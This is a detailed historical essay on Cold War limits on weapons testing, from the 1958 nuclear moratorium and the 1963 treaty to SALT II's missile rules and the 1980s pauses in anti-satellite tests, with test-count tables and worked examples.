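In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll in the Pacific yielded about 15 megatons, almost double the prediction. Its fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and people on a nearby atoll, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Radioactive rain from a Soviet test later fell on Japan. Many people began to see testing itself as a danger to their health, and governments at the United Nations repeatedly called for it to stop.

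In early 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a major series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. President Eisenhower rejected the proposal, but in August he offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October while negotiators worked on a permanent ban. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* attributes this change partly to public opposition and partly to a new committee of scientific advisers. The advisers told him that the United States could monitor a ban and would benefit from one, given how far each side's weapons development had progressed.

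A secret study from the same year, the U.S. Department of State's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, found that American heavy warheads were already close to the highest yield possible for their weight, but that light warheads for missiles such as Polaris could still be improved greatly. With unlimited testing, the group expected both countries to end up with similar warheads, and the Soviet Union to improve faster because it was behind. A halt would therefore have preserved some of the American lead. But both countries could partly make up for weaker warheads by building better missiles, and the group could not agree whether a halt would help or harm the United States.

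Both countries tested heavily before the deadline. The United States held 77 tests in 1958, up from 32 the year before, according to the Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests*. The Soviet Union held 34, up from 16, and did not stop until 3 November.

The moratorium was based on separate declarations, which soon weakened. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States no longer considered itself bound but would give notice before testing. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did.

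### Warhead work during the pause

American designers had recently mastered a new kind of warhead. A hydrogen bomb uses a small fission bomb, called the primary, to set off a more powerful second stage. In a "boosted" primary, small amounts of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, release extra neutrons that make the fission more efficient, so the whole weapon can be smaller and lighter. In *Hydronuclear Experiments*, a report for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Thorn and Westervelt (1987) say that by 1958 the United States had done the key tests that its later multiple-warhead and cruise missiles relied on.

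Engineers could therefore spend the pause turning tested designs into weapons. Livermore, the other American design laboratory, first proved its Polaris warhead in 1958, and submarines took the warhead to sea in 1960. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002), the laboratory was assigned four more warheads between February 1959 and December 1960.

The pause caused more trouble when designers had a question they could answer only by testing. A warhead should produce no significant nuclear yield if an accident sets off its conventional explosive at a single point. In June 1959 two Los Alamos scientists reported that the yield might depend on where the explosive was set off, so earlier safety tests might have made weapons look safer than they were. This cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems that had entered service the year before. The military restricted how crews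 handled the weapons, and factories stopped making some of them.

Without full tests, Los Alamos turned to what it called hydronuclear experiments. Scientists detonated the explosive around far too little uranium or plutonium for a nuclear explosion, then repeated the experiment with slightly more each time until they detected a chain reaction beginning to grow. They could then estimate how the complete weapon would behave in an accident. Eisenhower approved the experiments on the understanding that they were not weapon tests. Los Alamos did 35 of them, and the most energetic released as much fission energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive.

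The experiments identified a safer version of one weapon. The laboratory happened to have fully tested that version before the pause, so factories could switch to it. For a second weapon, scientists could specify a safe design but could not predict its yield, so the weapon had to wait until well after testing resumed. The test limit clearly delayed this weapon, whether or not one accepts Thorn and Westervelt's view that the episode is a warning against test bans.

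The pause also weakened the organisation that ran the tests. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) reports that the US Army had 1,000 people at the Pacific test site on Eniwetok at the end of 1958, and that its task group there had shrunk to 20 a year later. Ogle, who had led the test division at Los Alamos, blames tight budgets and a belief that the United States would never again test in the atmosphere.

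### The Soviet series of 1961

France had not promised to stop testing, and it held four tests between February 1960 and April 1961. The Soviet government warned in May 1961 that French testing might force it to test as well. On 30 August it announced that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September.

The Soviet Union set off 45 nuclear explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton, according to the foreword to Ogle's history. The biggest yielded about 50 megatons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and remains the largest nuclear explosion in history. The Soviet Union must have begun preparing this series while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States responded within two weeks, but only with small underground tests, and was not ready for a full atmospheric series until April 1962.

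The moratorium mostly postponed Soviet tests. The Soviet Union held 138 tests from 1959 to 1962, about 35 a year, compared with 16 a year over the previous four years. The American average fell from 36 to 27 between the same periods. A moratorium that ends in a burst of testing can delay individual weapons without reducing the number of tests, and the country that kept its test sites ready gains most when testing resumes.

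### The treaty of 1963

The talks on a complete ban failed mainly over underground tests, which seismometers could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted to inspect at least seven suspicious events a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. In July 1963 the two countries and Britain settled for banning tests only where each could detect the others' tests with its own sensors. They negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days, and it entered into force on 10 October.

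The treaty bans every nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, and has no expiry date. It covers peaceful explosions too, because outsiders could not easily tell them from weapon tests. A country may still explode a device underground, as long as no radioactive debris spreads beyond its borders. The treaty does not limit the number or yield of underground tests.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, made their support for the treaty conditional on four promises from President Kennedy. The government would run a comprehensive programme of underground tests, keep the weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere, and get better at detecting foreign tests. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

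### Test counts before and after 1963

The figures below come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which reproduces data from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They exclude the tests that Britain held jointly with the United States.

| Year | US tests | Of which underground | Soviet tests | Of which underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
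| 1958 | 77 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 10 | 59 | 1 |
| 1962 | 96 | 57 | 79 | 1 |
| 1963 | 47 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 45 | 9 | 9 |
| 1965 | 38 | 38 | 14 | 14 |
| 1966 | 48 | 48 | 18 | 18 |
| 1967 | 42 | 42 | 17 | 17 |
| 1968 | 56 | 56 | 17 | 17 |
| 1969 | 46 | 46 | 19 | 19 |
| 1970 | 39 | 39 | 16 | 16 |

The United States was already moving its tests underground when the treaty came. By the end of 1963 it had held 132 underground tests, 38 percent of its tests to that point, while the Soviet Union had held two. From 1964 both countries tested only underground. Over their whole testing histories, the United States held 79 percent of its tests underground and the Soviet Union 69 percent.

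American testing increased from 304 tests in 1954 to 1963 to 389 in 1964 to 1973, while Soviet testing fell from 213 to 174. The Soviet Union's busiest later years were 1978 and 1979, with 31 tests in each, still fewer than in 1958. These totals include explosions for purposes such as excavation and putting out oil-well fires, so the number of Soviet weapon tests fell by more than the totals did. Brookings' *Global Nuclear Weapons Tests, 1945-1998* lists 116 such Soviet explosions and 27 American ones.

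Inexperience with underground testing may explain part of the Soviet fall. The huge test series of 1961 and 1962 may also have contributed, since it must have given Soviet designers plenty of data to work through.

### Work that the treaty stopped

The treaty made very large tests impractical without mentioning yield. Ogle records a rule that planners in Nevada used in 1959 for the depth of an underground explosion:

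depth in feet = 550 × ∛(yield in kilotons)

Under a cautious rule for one test site, a one-kiloton test needs a hole 550 feet deep, and a one-megaton test needs 5,500 feet. The 50-megaton Soviet bomb would have needed a shaft of about 20,000 feet, or nearly four miles. No plausible version of the rule would have made such a test practical. In 1971, an American test of under five megatons beneath the Alaskan island of Amchitka was large enough to cause a public uproar.

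The two countries probably lost little from this. American designers had nearly reached the limit for heavy warheads by 1958, and the Soviet Union had already exploded its giant bomb.

Losing tests in the air and in space mattered more. In 1962 the United States set off an explosion of about a megaton, called Starfish, 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It unexpectedly damaged distant satellites. Designers of missile defences needed to know how such explosions would affect radars and communications, but after 1963 neither country could test this. The treaty also ruled out full-scale blast tests on missile silos and trials of a complete weapon from launch to explosion, such as the US Navy's 1962 test of a Polaris missile.

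Laboratories found partial substitutes for the banned tests, including X-ray generators, particle accelerators and large charges of ordinary explosive. Despite the treaty, the United States completed Spartan, a defensive missile whose warhead was meant to explode in space, and tested the warhead underground at Amchitka. Because the treaty ruled out a test in space, the people who would have had to rely on the weapon knew much less about how it would perform.

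### Work that continued underground

Designers kept making warheads smaller and lighter. Livermore began work on a warhead for the Minuteman missile in June 1964 and on one for the Poseidon missile in December 1966. By 1970 both warheads were in service on missiles that could each strike several targets. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* describes small hydrogen weapons as necessary for putting several warheads on Minuteman and dates them to 1962, so the treaty came too late to prevent that step. Livermore also developed warheads that killed with neutrons more than with blast, and others with a conventional explosive that is almost impossible to set off by accident.

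Testing underground was harder. Engineers used specially designed rigs to drill a shaft, typically 300 metres deep, then lowered the device into it with a canister of instruments above. The instruments had to send their readings up cables to the surface in the fraction of a second before the explosion vaporised them.

Underground testing was also expensive. In 1959 Los Alamos asked for four shafts costing $1.9 million in total, and Livermore's tunnels were expected to cost $9.1 million over two years, then another $9 million if testing resumed. The budget for all full-scale tests in the 1960 fiscal year was originally $17.5 million. These are estimates for a few early sites, and they don't show how much more each test cost than one in the atmosphere. But the United States conducted more tests after 1963 than before, so it could evidently afford the difference.

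### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted an agreement to sign at their summit in July, but the treaty on long-range missiles was not ready. A limit on the yield of underground tests was quicker to negotiate. Ifft, one of the American negotiators, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the talks took five weeks. The United States was considering a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, partly because larger tests in Nevada shook buildings in Las Vegas, and the two leaders settled on 150.

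The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, bans underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. It requires both countries to keep the number of tests "to a minimum" but sets no number. A companion treaty applied the same limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes. Neither treaty entered into force until December 1990, largely because of a long dispute over how to measure Soviet yields, but from 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit.

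Ifft disagrees with some supporters of a complete ban, who thought the ceiling was too high to matter. He counts at least 24 Soviet tests above it from 1972 to 1976, nearly a quarter of all Soviet tests in those years. He also counts at least 13 American tests above it, including the Amchitka test of 1971. As in 1958, the United States hurried to test before the deadline, with a series of high-yield explosions in March 1976.

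A limit on test yield restricts designers less than the same limit on weapon yield, because they can learn much from a test at reduced yield. The working group's 1958 report suggested that a new lightweight hydrogen warhead might need a test at about a quarter of its full yield. If that was still true in 1976, when the 150-kiloton test limit took effect, a test at the limit could support a 600-kiloton weapon. Livermore began work on a new strategic bomb, a cruise missile warhead and the warhead for the Peacekeeper missile after that date.

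The instruction to keep tests to a minimum had no visible effect on Soviet testing, which rose from an average of 21 tests a year in 1971–75 to 25 in 1976–84. The American average fell from 24 to 18, but it had been falling since the late 1960s.

### Whether the limits slowed new warheads

The harshest verdict on the 1963 treaty is that it only protected public health. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* says the treaty did not slow or constrain testing, which "simply went underground". As evidence, it says that 54 percent of American tests between 1945 and 1980 took place after 1963. The Department of Energy's figures, which include tests it kept secret until the 1990s, put the share at 60 percent. These figures support the verdict for the United States, but the Soviet figures do not. Test counts also do not show that trials in air and space stopped altogether.

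Test counts also measure effort rather than how often a usable new weapon appears. Livermore's list of its warheads is a closer measure of the pace of innovation. The laboratory took on nine between September 1955 and December 1960, including the four during the moratorium, and nine more over the next 21 years, one of them a modification of an earlier warhead. The treaty is unlikely to be the main cause, because the slowdown began in 1961, shortly before testing peaked. By then the United States had light warheads that worked and had less need of new ones. The list also leaves out Los Alamos and the Soviet Union, so it isn't enough to settle the question for either country's arsenal.

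The evidence better supports the view that the treaty raised costs and blocked some lines of work. The treaty left both countries less sure how a missile defence would work and ended tests of enormous bombs, but the United States paid the higher costs and continued developing ordinary warheads.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty succeeded quickly as a health measure. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never again tested in the atmosphere, although France and China, which did not sign, conducted 69 more atmospheric tests by 1980. The National Academies argues that this success weakened the campaign for a complete ban, because people worried less about tests when they could not see them or breathe in their fallout. For the next 14 years, governments made little serious effort to negotiate a complete ban, and the two superpowers conducted more than 700 underground tests.

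## Limits on new missile types and flight tests

The nuclear test treaties restricted warheads but not the missiles that carry them. From the late 1960s, American officials and legislators tried to use the visibility of flight tests to slow missile development. They first tried to stop flight tests of one especially dangerous design. Later, negotiators set rules for how much a government could change a missile before it counted as a new one.

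### The attempt to halt multiple-warhead tests

The first intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres, carried one warhead each. By the early 1960s, engineers could fit several warheads on one missile, but these fell together on a single target. Engineers then designed a missile whose upper section, or "bus", releases its warheads one after another towards widely separated targets. Each warhead sits in a reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere, so the system is called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs.

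The United States first flew a MIRV in August 1968. The Pentagon wanted MIRVs to get American missiles past the defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), a House Committee on Foreign Affairs report on hearings that summer, describes critics' fear that one accurate missile with MIRVs could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which would give each side a strong reason to fire first in a crisis.

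Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile, while radar could show warheads separating during a test. To ban MIRVs without inspectors, the two governments therefore had to act before either had tested the weapon enough to trust it. After that "point of no return", each would have to assume that the other was deploying it.

Kieninger (2016) reports in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that the United States had flown seven MIRV tests of its Minuteman missile by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the next year. Even if all seven had succeeded, they would have shown with 95 percent confidence only that the missile was at least 65 percent reliable. With 28 successes in 28 tests, that minimum would have risen to about 90 percent. A halt to testing in mid-1969 would have left the United States with a promising prototype that its commanders had little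 reason to rely on.

In April 1969, Senator Edward Brooke urged President Nixon to propose to the Soviet Union a joint moratorium on MIRV tests, and 113 members of the House sponsored similar resolutions. Gerard Smith, who would lead the American side in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), proposed that both countries "stop where we are" on missiles and missile defences.

The military disagreed. In June 1969 Wheeler, in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, called a test ban a limit on technology that was "neither desirable nor feasible". Some witnesses told the House subcommittee that the Soviet Union could cheat by, for example, releasing only one warhead from a MIRV bus or hiding all but one from radar in a cloud of metal strips. The subcommittee therefore wanted extra rules on how each side could fly its missiles. Most witnesses also thought a ban would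 have to cover the simpler clusters of warheads, because American analysts could not agree which kind the Soviet Union was testing.

When the two governments finally made offers, in April 1970, the offers did not match:

| | Testing | Production | Deployment | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American offer | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet offer | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

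Each offer suited the country that made it. The United States had nearly finished its tests, so a test ban would have preserved its lead, while the Soviet Union needed more tests to catch up. In Kieninger's account, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, added the demand for inspectors so that the Soviet Union would refuse. Nixon's outside advisory committee on arms control and Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought the United States could monitor a ban without inspectors. Arms Control Wonk (2016) also concludes that the administration cared more about its freedom of action than about verification.

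Kissinger later gave other reasons in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He said that MIRVs were the only new offensive programme with funding, that he had doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones, and that the Soviet Union had ignored American hints about a ban. The last reason is weak, because Nixon had forbidden his delegation to raise the subject in the first round of talks or to explore Soviet views on it. But the Soviet delegation did not raise it either, and nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a fair offer.

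The United States completed its MIRV flight tests in the summer of 1970. A flight-test ban after that would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind. The Soviet Union began its own MIRV tests in 1973 and started deploying the missiles in 1974. In 1969, American arms-control officials had predicted that the Soviet Union could have ICBMs with up to eight MIRVs by 1978.

By then Kissinger wanted a halt, and in May 1973 he proposed a freeze that would have stopped Soviet tests of land-based MIRVs while letting the United States keep its own. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The American lead in testing had lasted about five years. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so the United States had more to fear from MIRVs once both countries had them.

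### One new type for each side

SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, accepted MIRVs and instead tried to restrict the next generation of missiles. Carter had first proposed banning all new types of ICBM, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), but the Soviet Union refused. The two sides settled on allowing one new type each.

The treaty, reprinted as *SALT II Text* (1979), banned flight tests and deployment of any ICBM type that had not flown by 1 May 1979, but allowed each country one new "light" ICBM. A light ICBM could not exceed the Soviet SS-19 in weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is the payload a missile can carry, which consists of its reentry vehicles, the bus that aims them, and any decoys meant to confuse defences.

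An ICBM counted as a new type if it differed from every missile already tested in any of these ways:

- the number of stages
- the type of fuel, liquid or solid, in any stage
- the length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 percent

Suppose a country has an old missile and its engineers draw up two improved versions. The figures are invented.

| | Old missile | Version A | Version B |
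|---|---|---|---|
| Stages and fuel | Three, solid | Three, solid | Three, solid |
| Length | 20 m | 20.8 m (+4%) | 20.8 m (+4%) |
| Largest diameter | 1.80 m | 1.88 m (+4.4%) | 1.88 m (+4.4%) |
| Launch weight | 50,000 kg | 52,000 kg (+4%) | 52,000 kg (+4%) |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,045 kg (+4.5%) | 1,055 kg (+5.5%) |
| Under the treaty | | Same type | New type |

Under SALT II, increasing a missile's payload by more than 5 percent would make it a new type, so a difference of ten kilograms could separate a permitted upgrade from a new missile. A cut of more than 5 percent would also make it a new type, unless the cut came from carrying fewer warheads or decoys. A country could not get around the limit by adding 4 percent every few years, because the treaty compared each version with missiles tested by May 1979.

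The list left out a missile's accuracy, its electronics and the power of its warheads. Version A could have a new guidance system that halved its average miss distance and still count as the old missile, even though better accuracy made MIRVs dangerous to silos. Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the talks, later called the new-type rule "only a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

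Engineers also had some freedom with the one new missile. They could not change the number of stages or the type of fuel after the first launch, but they could change the missile's size until the twenty-fifth launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came first. After that, the 5 percent margins applied. A government could therefore experiment during development but could not replace the finished missile with a much larger one under the same name.

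### Warhead caps based on tests

SALT II also limited how many warheads each missile could carry. No existing type of ICBM could fly with more reentry vehicles than it had already carried in a flight test. The maximum was ten for the Soviet SS-18, the largest ICBM. The new light ICBM could also carry up to ten, and submarine missiles could carry up to 14.

No one could see inside a deployed missile, so the treaty counted every missile of a type as having MIRVs if one of that type had flown with them. This partly solved the problem that had made the MIRV ban urgent in 1969.

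The treaty also addressed one of the tricks that witnesses had described to the House subcommittee. Because a bus manoeuvres before releasing each warhead, a country could rehearse twelve releases while letting go of only ten warheads. The treaty counted the manoeuvres whether or not a warhead came off. It also banned testing an existing type of MIRV missile with lighter reentry vehicles than before, because lighter vehicles would have made room for more of them.

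The United States had tested Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three, and promised to keep to that limit. The promise constrained it little because it had no plans to add more. The cap on warheads per missile mattered more for large Soviet missiles. Kieninger cites intelligence projections that the Soviet Union might have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. In 1986, Reagan said that all Soviet ballistic missiles, including those on submarines, carried just over 9,000 warheads. The cap may account for some of the difference, but the projections may also have been too high.

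### The SS-25

The Senate never voted on SALT II, but in 1982 President Reagan said the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. That October the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a solid-fuel missile with ten warheads, and declared it to be its one new type. Early in 1983 it began testing the SS-25, a smaller missile with one warhead.

The Soviet government said the SS-25 was a modernised version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. After watching the tests for two years, the US government formally judged the SS-25 to be a prohibited second new type. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's. Marshal Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

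Miller (1985), in *SALT Shakers*, described this as a dispute about facts, since the treaty's wording was clear. He noted that the Soviet Union had deployed few SS-13s and American intelligence reportedly knew less about them than about more important missiles. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), thought the Soviet Union was trying to exploit the treaty's loopholes and ambiguities.

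The American finding was probably right, although the poor data on the old missile gives the Soviet case some support. For the two throw-weights to be within 5 percent of each other, the SS-13's true throw-weight would have to be about 18 percent higher than the American estimate for that missile, and the SS-25's about 18 percent lower than the estimate for it. Errors of that size are possible, but both would have had to favor the Soviet case.

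Even so, the case shows how hard it is to enforce a 5 percent margin when one side must estimate the other's payload from a distance. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing, had argued that new missiles need long and visible testing, so the United States would have plenty of warning of any violation. American sensors did provide warning, picking up the SS-25 during its first tests, more than two years before deployment. The difficulty was proving that the missile counted as new under the treaty, and then getting the Soviet Union to stop.

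### Encrypted telemetry

The best evidence about throw-weight came from telemetry, the data a missile radios to its engineers during a test. A missile usually sends these measurements, such as fuel flow, on 40 to 60 channels. Other countries can intercept them and calculate the missile's range, launch weight and payload.

The Soviet Union had encrypted some channels since the mid-1970s. American negotiators wanted to restrict the practice, but for several years they were not allowed to mention encryption because what the United States could intercept was so secret. A Soviet negotiator eventually brought it up.

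The two sides agreed on a vague rule that let each encrypt its telemetry except when doing so "impedes verification of compliance" with the treaty. Neither side wanted to give up encryption entirely, and a list of channels that had to stay open would have shown the Soviet Union which ones the Americans could read and found useful. The need to protect this information also made the rule hard to apply. When the United States complained, the Soviet Union asked for specifics, and a full answer would have revealed American methods.

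Soviet encryption increased sharply around 1981. According to American officials, it was heaviest on the SS-25, the missile whose throw-weight was in dispute. The United States called this a violation, while the Soviet Union insisted it had stayed within the rule. Encryption would have helped hide a payload that was too large, but the Soviet Union also encrypted data on missiles it was allowed to test.

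Earle thought the increase was a response to Washington's decision not to ratify the treaty. Miller also blamed the lack of ratification, because it kept the two countries' joint commission for compliance complaints from working out how much encryption was too much. The commission had settled a similar dispute over missile silos in the 1970s, but the Soviet Union would not discuss SALT II there while the United States refused to ratify it. The START treaty of 1991 avoided the problem by banning most encryption and requiring each side to give the other recordings of its telemetry.

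### The end of SALT II

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its nuclear forces on the SALT limits. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1986), he gave the SS-25 and encrypted telemetry as two of the main reasons, along with a radar that he said violated the treaty on missile defences. He also called SALT II "fundamentally flawed" because it allowed both sides to add weapons, and said it would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it.

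The United States then prepared to exceed one of the treaty's numerical caps, not its limit on new missile types. Reagan planned to put cruise missiles on a 131st B-52 bomber near the end of the year without retiring other weapons. But he had argued in 1985 that the SS-25 entitled the United States to a second new ICBM, and in 1986 he asked the Pentagon for options for a small one.

### What each side built

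The table compares the ICBMs that were in question when the treaty was signed, or soon after, with their status in mid-1986.

| Missile | Position under SALT II | Status in mid-1986 |
|---|---|---|
| MX, or Peacekeeper (US) | The one new American type | Reagan was seeking 100 |
| Midgetman (US) | Would have been a second new type | In early development, with no flight tests |
| SS-16 (USSR) | Banned by name | The Soviet Union had promised not to produce it |
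| SS-24 (USSR) | The one new Soviet type | In testing, close to deployment |
| SS-25 (USSR) | Disputed | 72 deployed, by the American count |

The new-type rule did not require the United States to give up any missile it was ready to build. Negotiators had set the limit at one new type per side partly so that the United States could go ahead with the MX. American officials said that work on Midgetman was legal because the missile was still far from its first flight. They were correct, since the rule banned flight tests and deployment but not design.

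The clearest Soviet concession was the SS-16, a single-warhead missile the Soviet Union had already flight-tested. It promised not to produce, test or deploy the missile, or to make its third stage. But a State Department summary lists the SS-16 among earlier Soviet solid-fuel missiles of about the same size as the SS-25, which the Soviet Union later deployed. The ban may therefore have delayed Soviet deployment of a small missile by a few years.

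The new-type rule also did not apply to submarine missiles or cruise missiles, though other parts of the treaty restricted their weight, warheads or numbers. The Soviet Union brought two new submarine missiles into service in the 1980s, and in 1986 Reagan sped up work on an advanced American cruise missile. Both countries probably wanted these weapons anyway, so the programmes are weak evidence that the rule redirected effort. But they show that a country could keep modernising its nuclear forces while observing the rule.

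### Flight-test quotas

A cap on the number of test flights would have avoided the argument about the SS-25's weight. Outsiders would only have needed to count launches, because every launch would have counted toward the cap whether the missile was old or new.

The United States made such an offer in March 1977, when Secretary of State Cyrus Vance took a new SALT proposal to Moscow. It combined deep cuts in long-range weapons with a ban on new ICBM types and a yearly limit on missile flight tests. The Soviet government rejected the whole package, mainly because the cuts went far beyond what Brezhnev had agreed with President Ford at Vladivostok in 1974. The rejection is therefore weak evidence about whether the Soviets would have accepted a flight-test limit by itself. SALT II barred each country from increasing its number of test launchers by 15 percent or more, but it did not limit the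 number of flights.

A quota on flight tests could have slowed the American MIRV programme. Its 28 planned Minuteman tests took less than two years, from August 1968 to June 1970. Under a quota of six flights a year, they would have taken almost five years, even if the United States had flown no other missiles. Negotiators would then have had until about 1973 to agree on a ban.

A flight-test quota has its own weaknesses. Engineers can learn more from each flight by adding instruments and testing several changes at once. Routine checks on old missiles would also use up part of the quota. Supporters of the quota might welcome this, but military leaders would not.

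Lora Lumpe, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, went further in the 1990s and proposed a worldwide ban on flight tests of ballistic missiles. A complete ban is easier to monitor than a quota because any test flight is a violation. It would be hardest on countries that had not yet built a long-range missile, since those with tested missiles could keep them for years before losing confidence in them. Rockets that launch satellites would be a serious loophole because they use much of the same technology. However, a satellite launch does not test a reentry vehicle, so a country that relied on such launches would leave an important part of its weapon unproven.

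Less reliable missiles could make a surprise attack less attractive. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in separate silos, and one country fires a missile at each of the other's silos. If 90 percent of missiles work and each working one destroys its target, 100 silos survive, leaving the victim about 90 working missiles for retaliation. If reliability falls to 70 percent on both sides, 300 silos survive, leaving about 210 working missiles. The attacker then faces more than twice as many working missiles, even though the victim's missiles are also less reliable.

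MIRVs weaken this argument. An attacker with enough warheads could target each silo with two, launched on different missiles. At 70 percent reliability, only about 90 silos would survive, and about 63 of their missiles would work. A flight-test ban would have done more for stability in 1969, before either country had fully tested MIRVs, than it could after both had deployed them.

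## Pauses in anti-satellite weapon tests

Anti-satellite weapons (ASATs) disable or destroy satellites. Governments have paused ASAT tests twice, with different aims. In the 1980s the Soviet Union, and then the US Congress, halted tests that could have made the weapons reliable. In 2022 the United States gave up one kind of test, mainly because it scatters debris in orbit.

### The two weapons of the early 1980s

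*The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* describes two ways to reach a satellite. A direct-ascent weapon flies straight up into its target's path. An orbital interceptor is a satellite that circles the Earth at least once before closing in on its target. Unless its guidance is very accurate, either kind needs a nuclear warhead or a sensor that homes in on the target during the final approach. The American anti-satellite weapons of the 1960s had nuclear warheads, which would have damaged American satellites as well as Soviet ones.

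By 1983 the Soviet Union had a non-nuclear orbital interceptor and the United States was developing a non-nuclear missile. The figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Space Weapons Race* (1983), which argued for a pause in testing. The American missile's reach was secret, so its figure is an estimate.

| | Soviet interceptor | American missile |
|---|---|---|
| Launched from | A fixed pad, on a rocket about 46 metres long | An F-15 fighter, on a rocket about 5.5 metres long |
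| Route | One or two orbits | Straight up, in about ten minutes |
| Homing sensor | Radar or heat | Heat |
| Way of destroying the target | Explosive charge and shrapnel | Collision |
| Highest reach | About 1,500 km | About 500 km |
| Tests by November 1983 | 20 | None in flight |

The Soviet Union had tried three versions of its interceptor. The one that homed by radar and attacked on its second orbit succeeded in about seven of ten tests. A version that attacked on its first orbit succeeded less often. The third homed on the target's heat, which would have given the target no warning, but it failed all six of its tests, the last in June 1982. The US Air Force chief of staff, General Allen, told the Senate that the Soviet weapon had "a very questionable operational capability for a few launches".

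Most of the American missile was built from proven parts. Its first stage was based on a missile already in service, and its second stage had flown on more than a hundred space launches. The new part was the Miniature Homing Vehicle, a warhead less than 30 centimetres wide that was designed to find a satellite by its heat and ram it. Problems with its sensor had already delayed the first test against a target in space by about a year.

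### From Andropov's pledge to the American ban

The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed limits on anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons in 1978 and 1979. The main obstacle, according to *ASAT Arms Control*, a chapter of a report for Congress, was that the Soviet Union had a weapon the United States considered operational, while the American one had never flown. A short pause in testing would have let American engineers keep working on the ground while Soviet flights stopped, but an indefinite ban might have left the United States permanently behind. The talks lapsed as relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

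On 18 August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told visiting American senators that his country would not be "the first to put into outer space any type of anti-satellite weapon". The pledge would last as long as other countries refrained from stationing such weapons in space. It was unclear whether the pledge covered weapons launched from the ground or from aircraft, or tests of components. Later that month the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that would have banned all anti-satellite weapon tests and required both sides to destroy their existing systems.

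The Reagan administration showed no interest in negotiating. Some American experts thought the Soviet proposals were propaganda, while others thought Moscow really wanted to stop a technology in which the United States was likely to excel, and to hinder Reagan's new plan for missile defences in space.

Congress then used the defence budget to restrict American tests. For fiscal year 1984 it barred tests against objects in space unless the President certified that he was seeking a treaty in good faith and that the tests were necessary. For 1985 it added more conditions, ruled out any such test before March and allowed no more than three. The Air Force carried out one of the three in September 1985, destroying an old American satellite with a missile launched from an F-15.

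Later that year Congress barred all tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also held off, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a 'Star Wars' Threat of Own* reported in April 1986 that the United States had already put two targets into orbit for its next test. The ban prevented it from firing at them.

In the same month, the Soviet press agency Novosti warned that Moscow would end its moratorium if the United States tested a weapon against a target in space. The United States had run such a test seven months earlier, and Moscow had kept its moratorium. The two governments never signed an agreement, but each now had a reason not to test as long as the other held off.

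### Whether the pause held back the homing sensor

In 1983 the Federation of American Scientists claimed that a pause in tests against objects in space "would effectively freeze the development of such weapons". It argued that engineers could test the rocket and the aircraft in other ways, but that only an interception would properly test the homing sensor. The American warhead had to hit its target directly, and a shot at an empty point in space could not show that it would do so.

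The Soviet record supports this claim. The heat-seeking version had failed all six of its tests when testing stopped, which at 95 percent confidence is consistent with any true success rate up to 39 percent. Soviet engineers may have understood what went wrong, but they could not show that they had fixed it.

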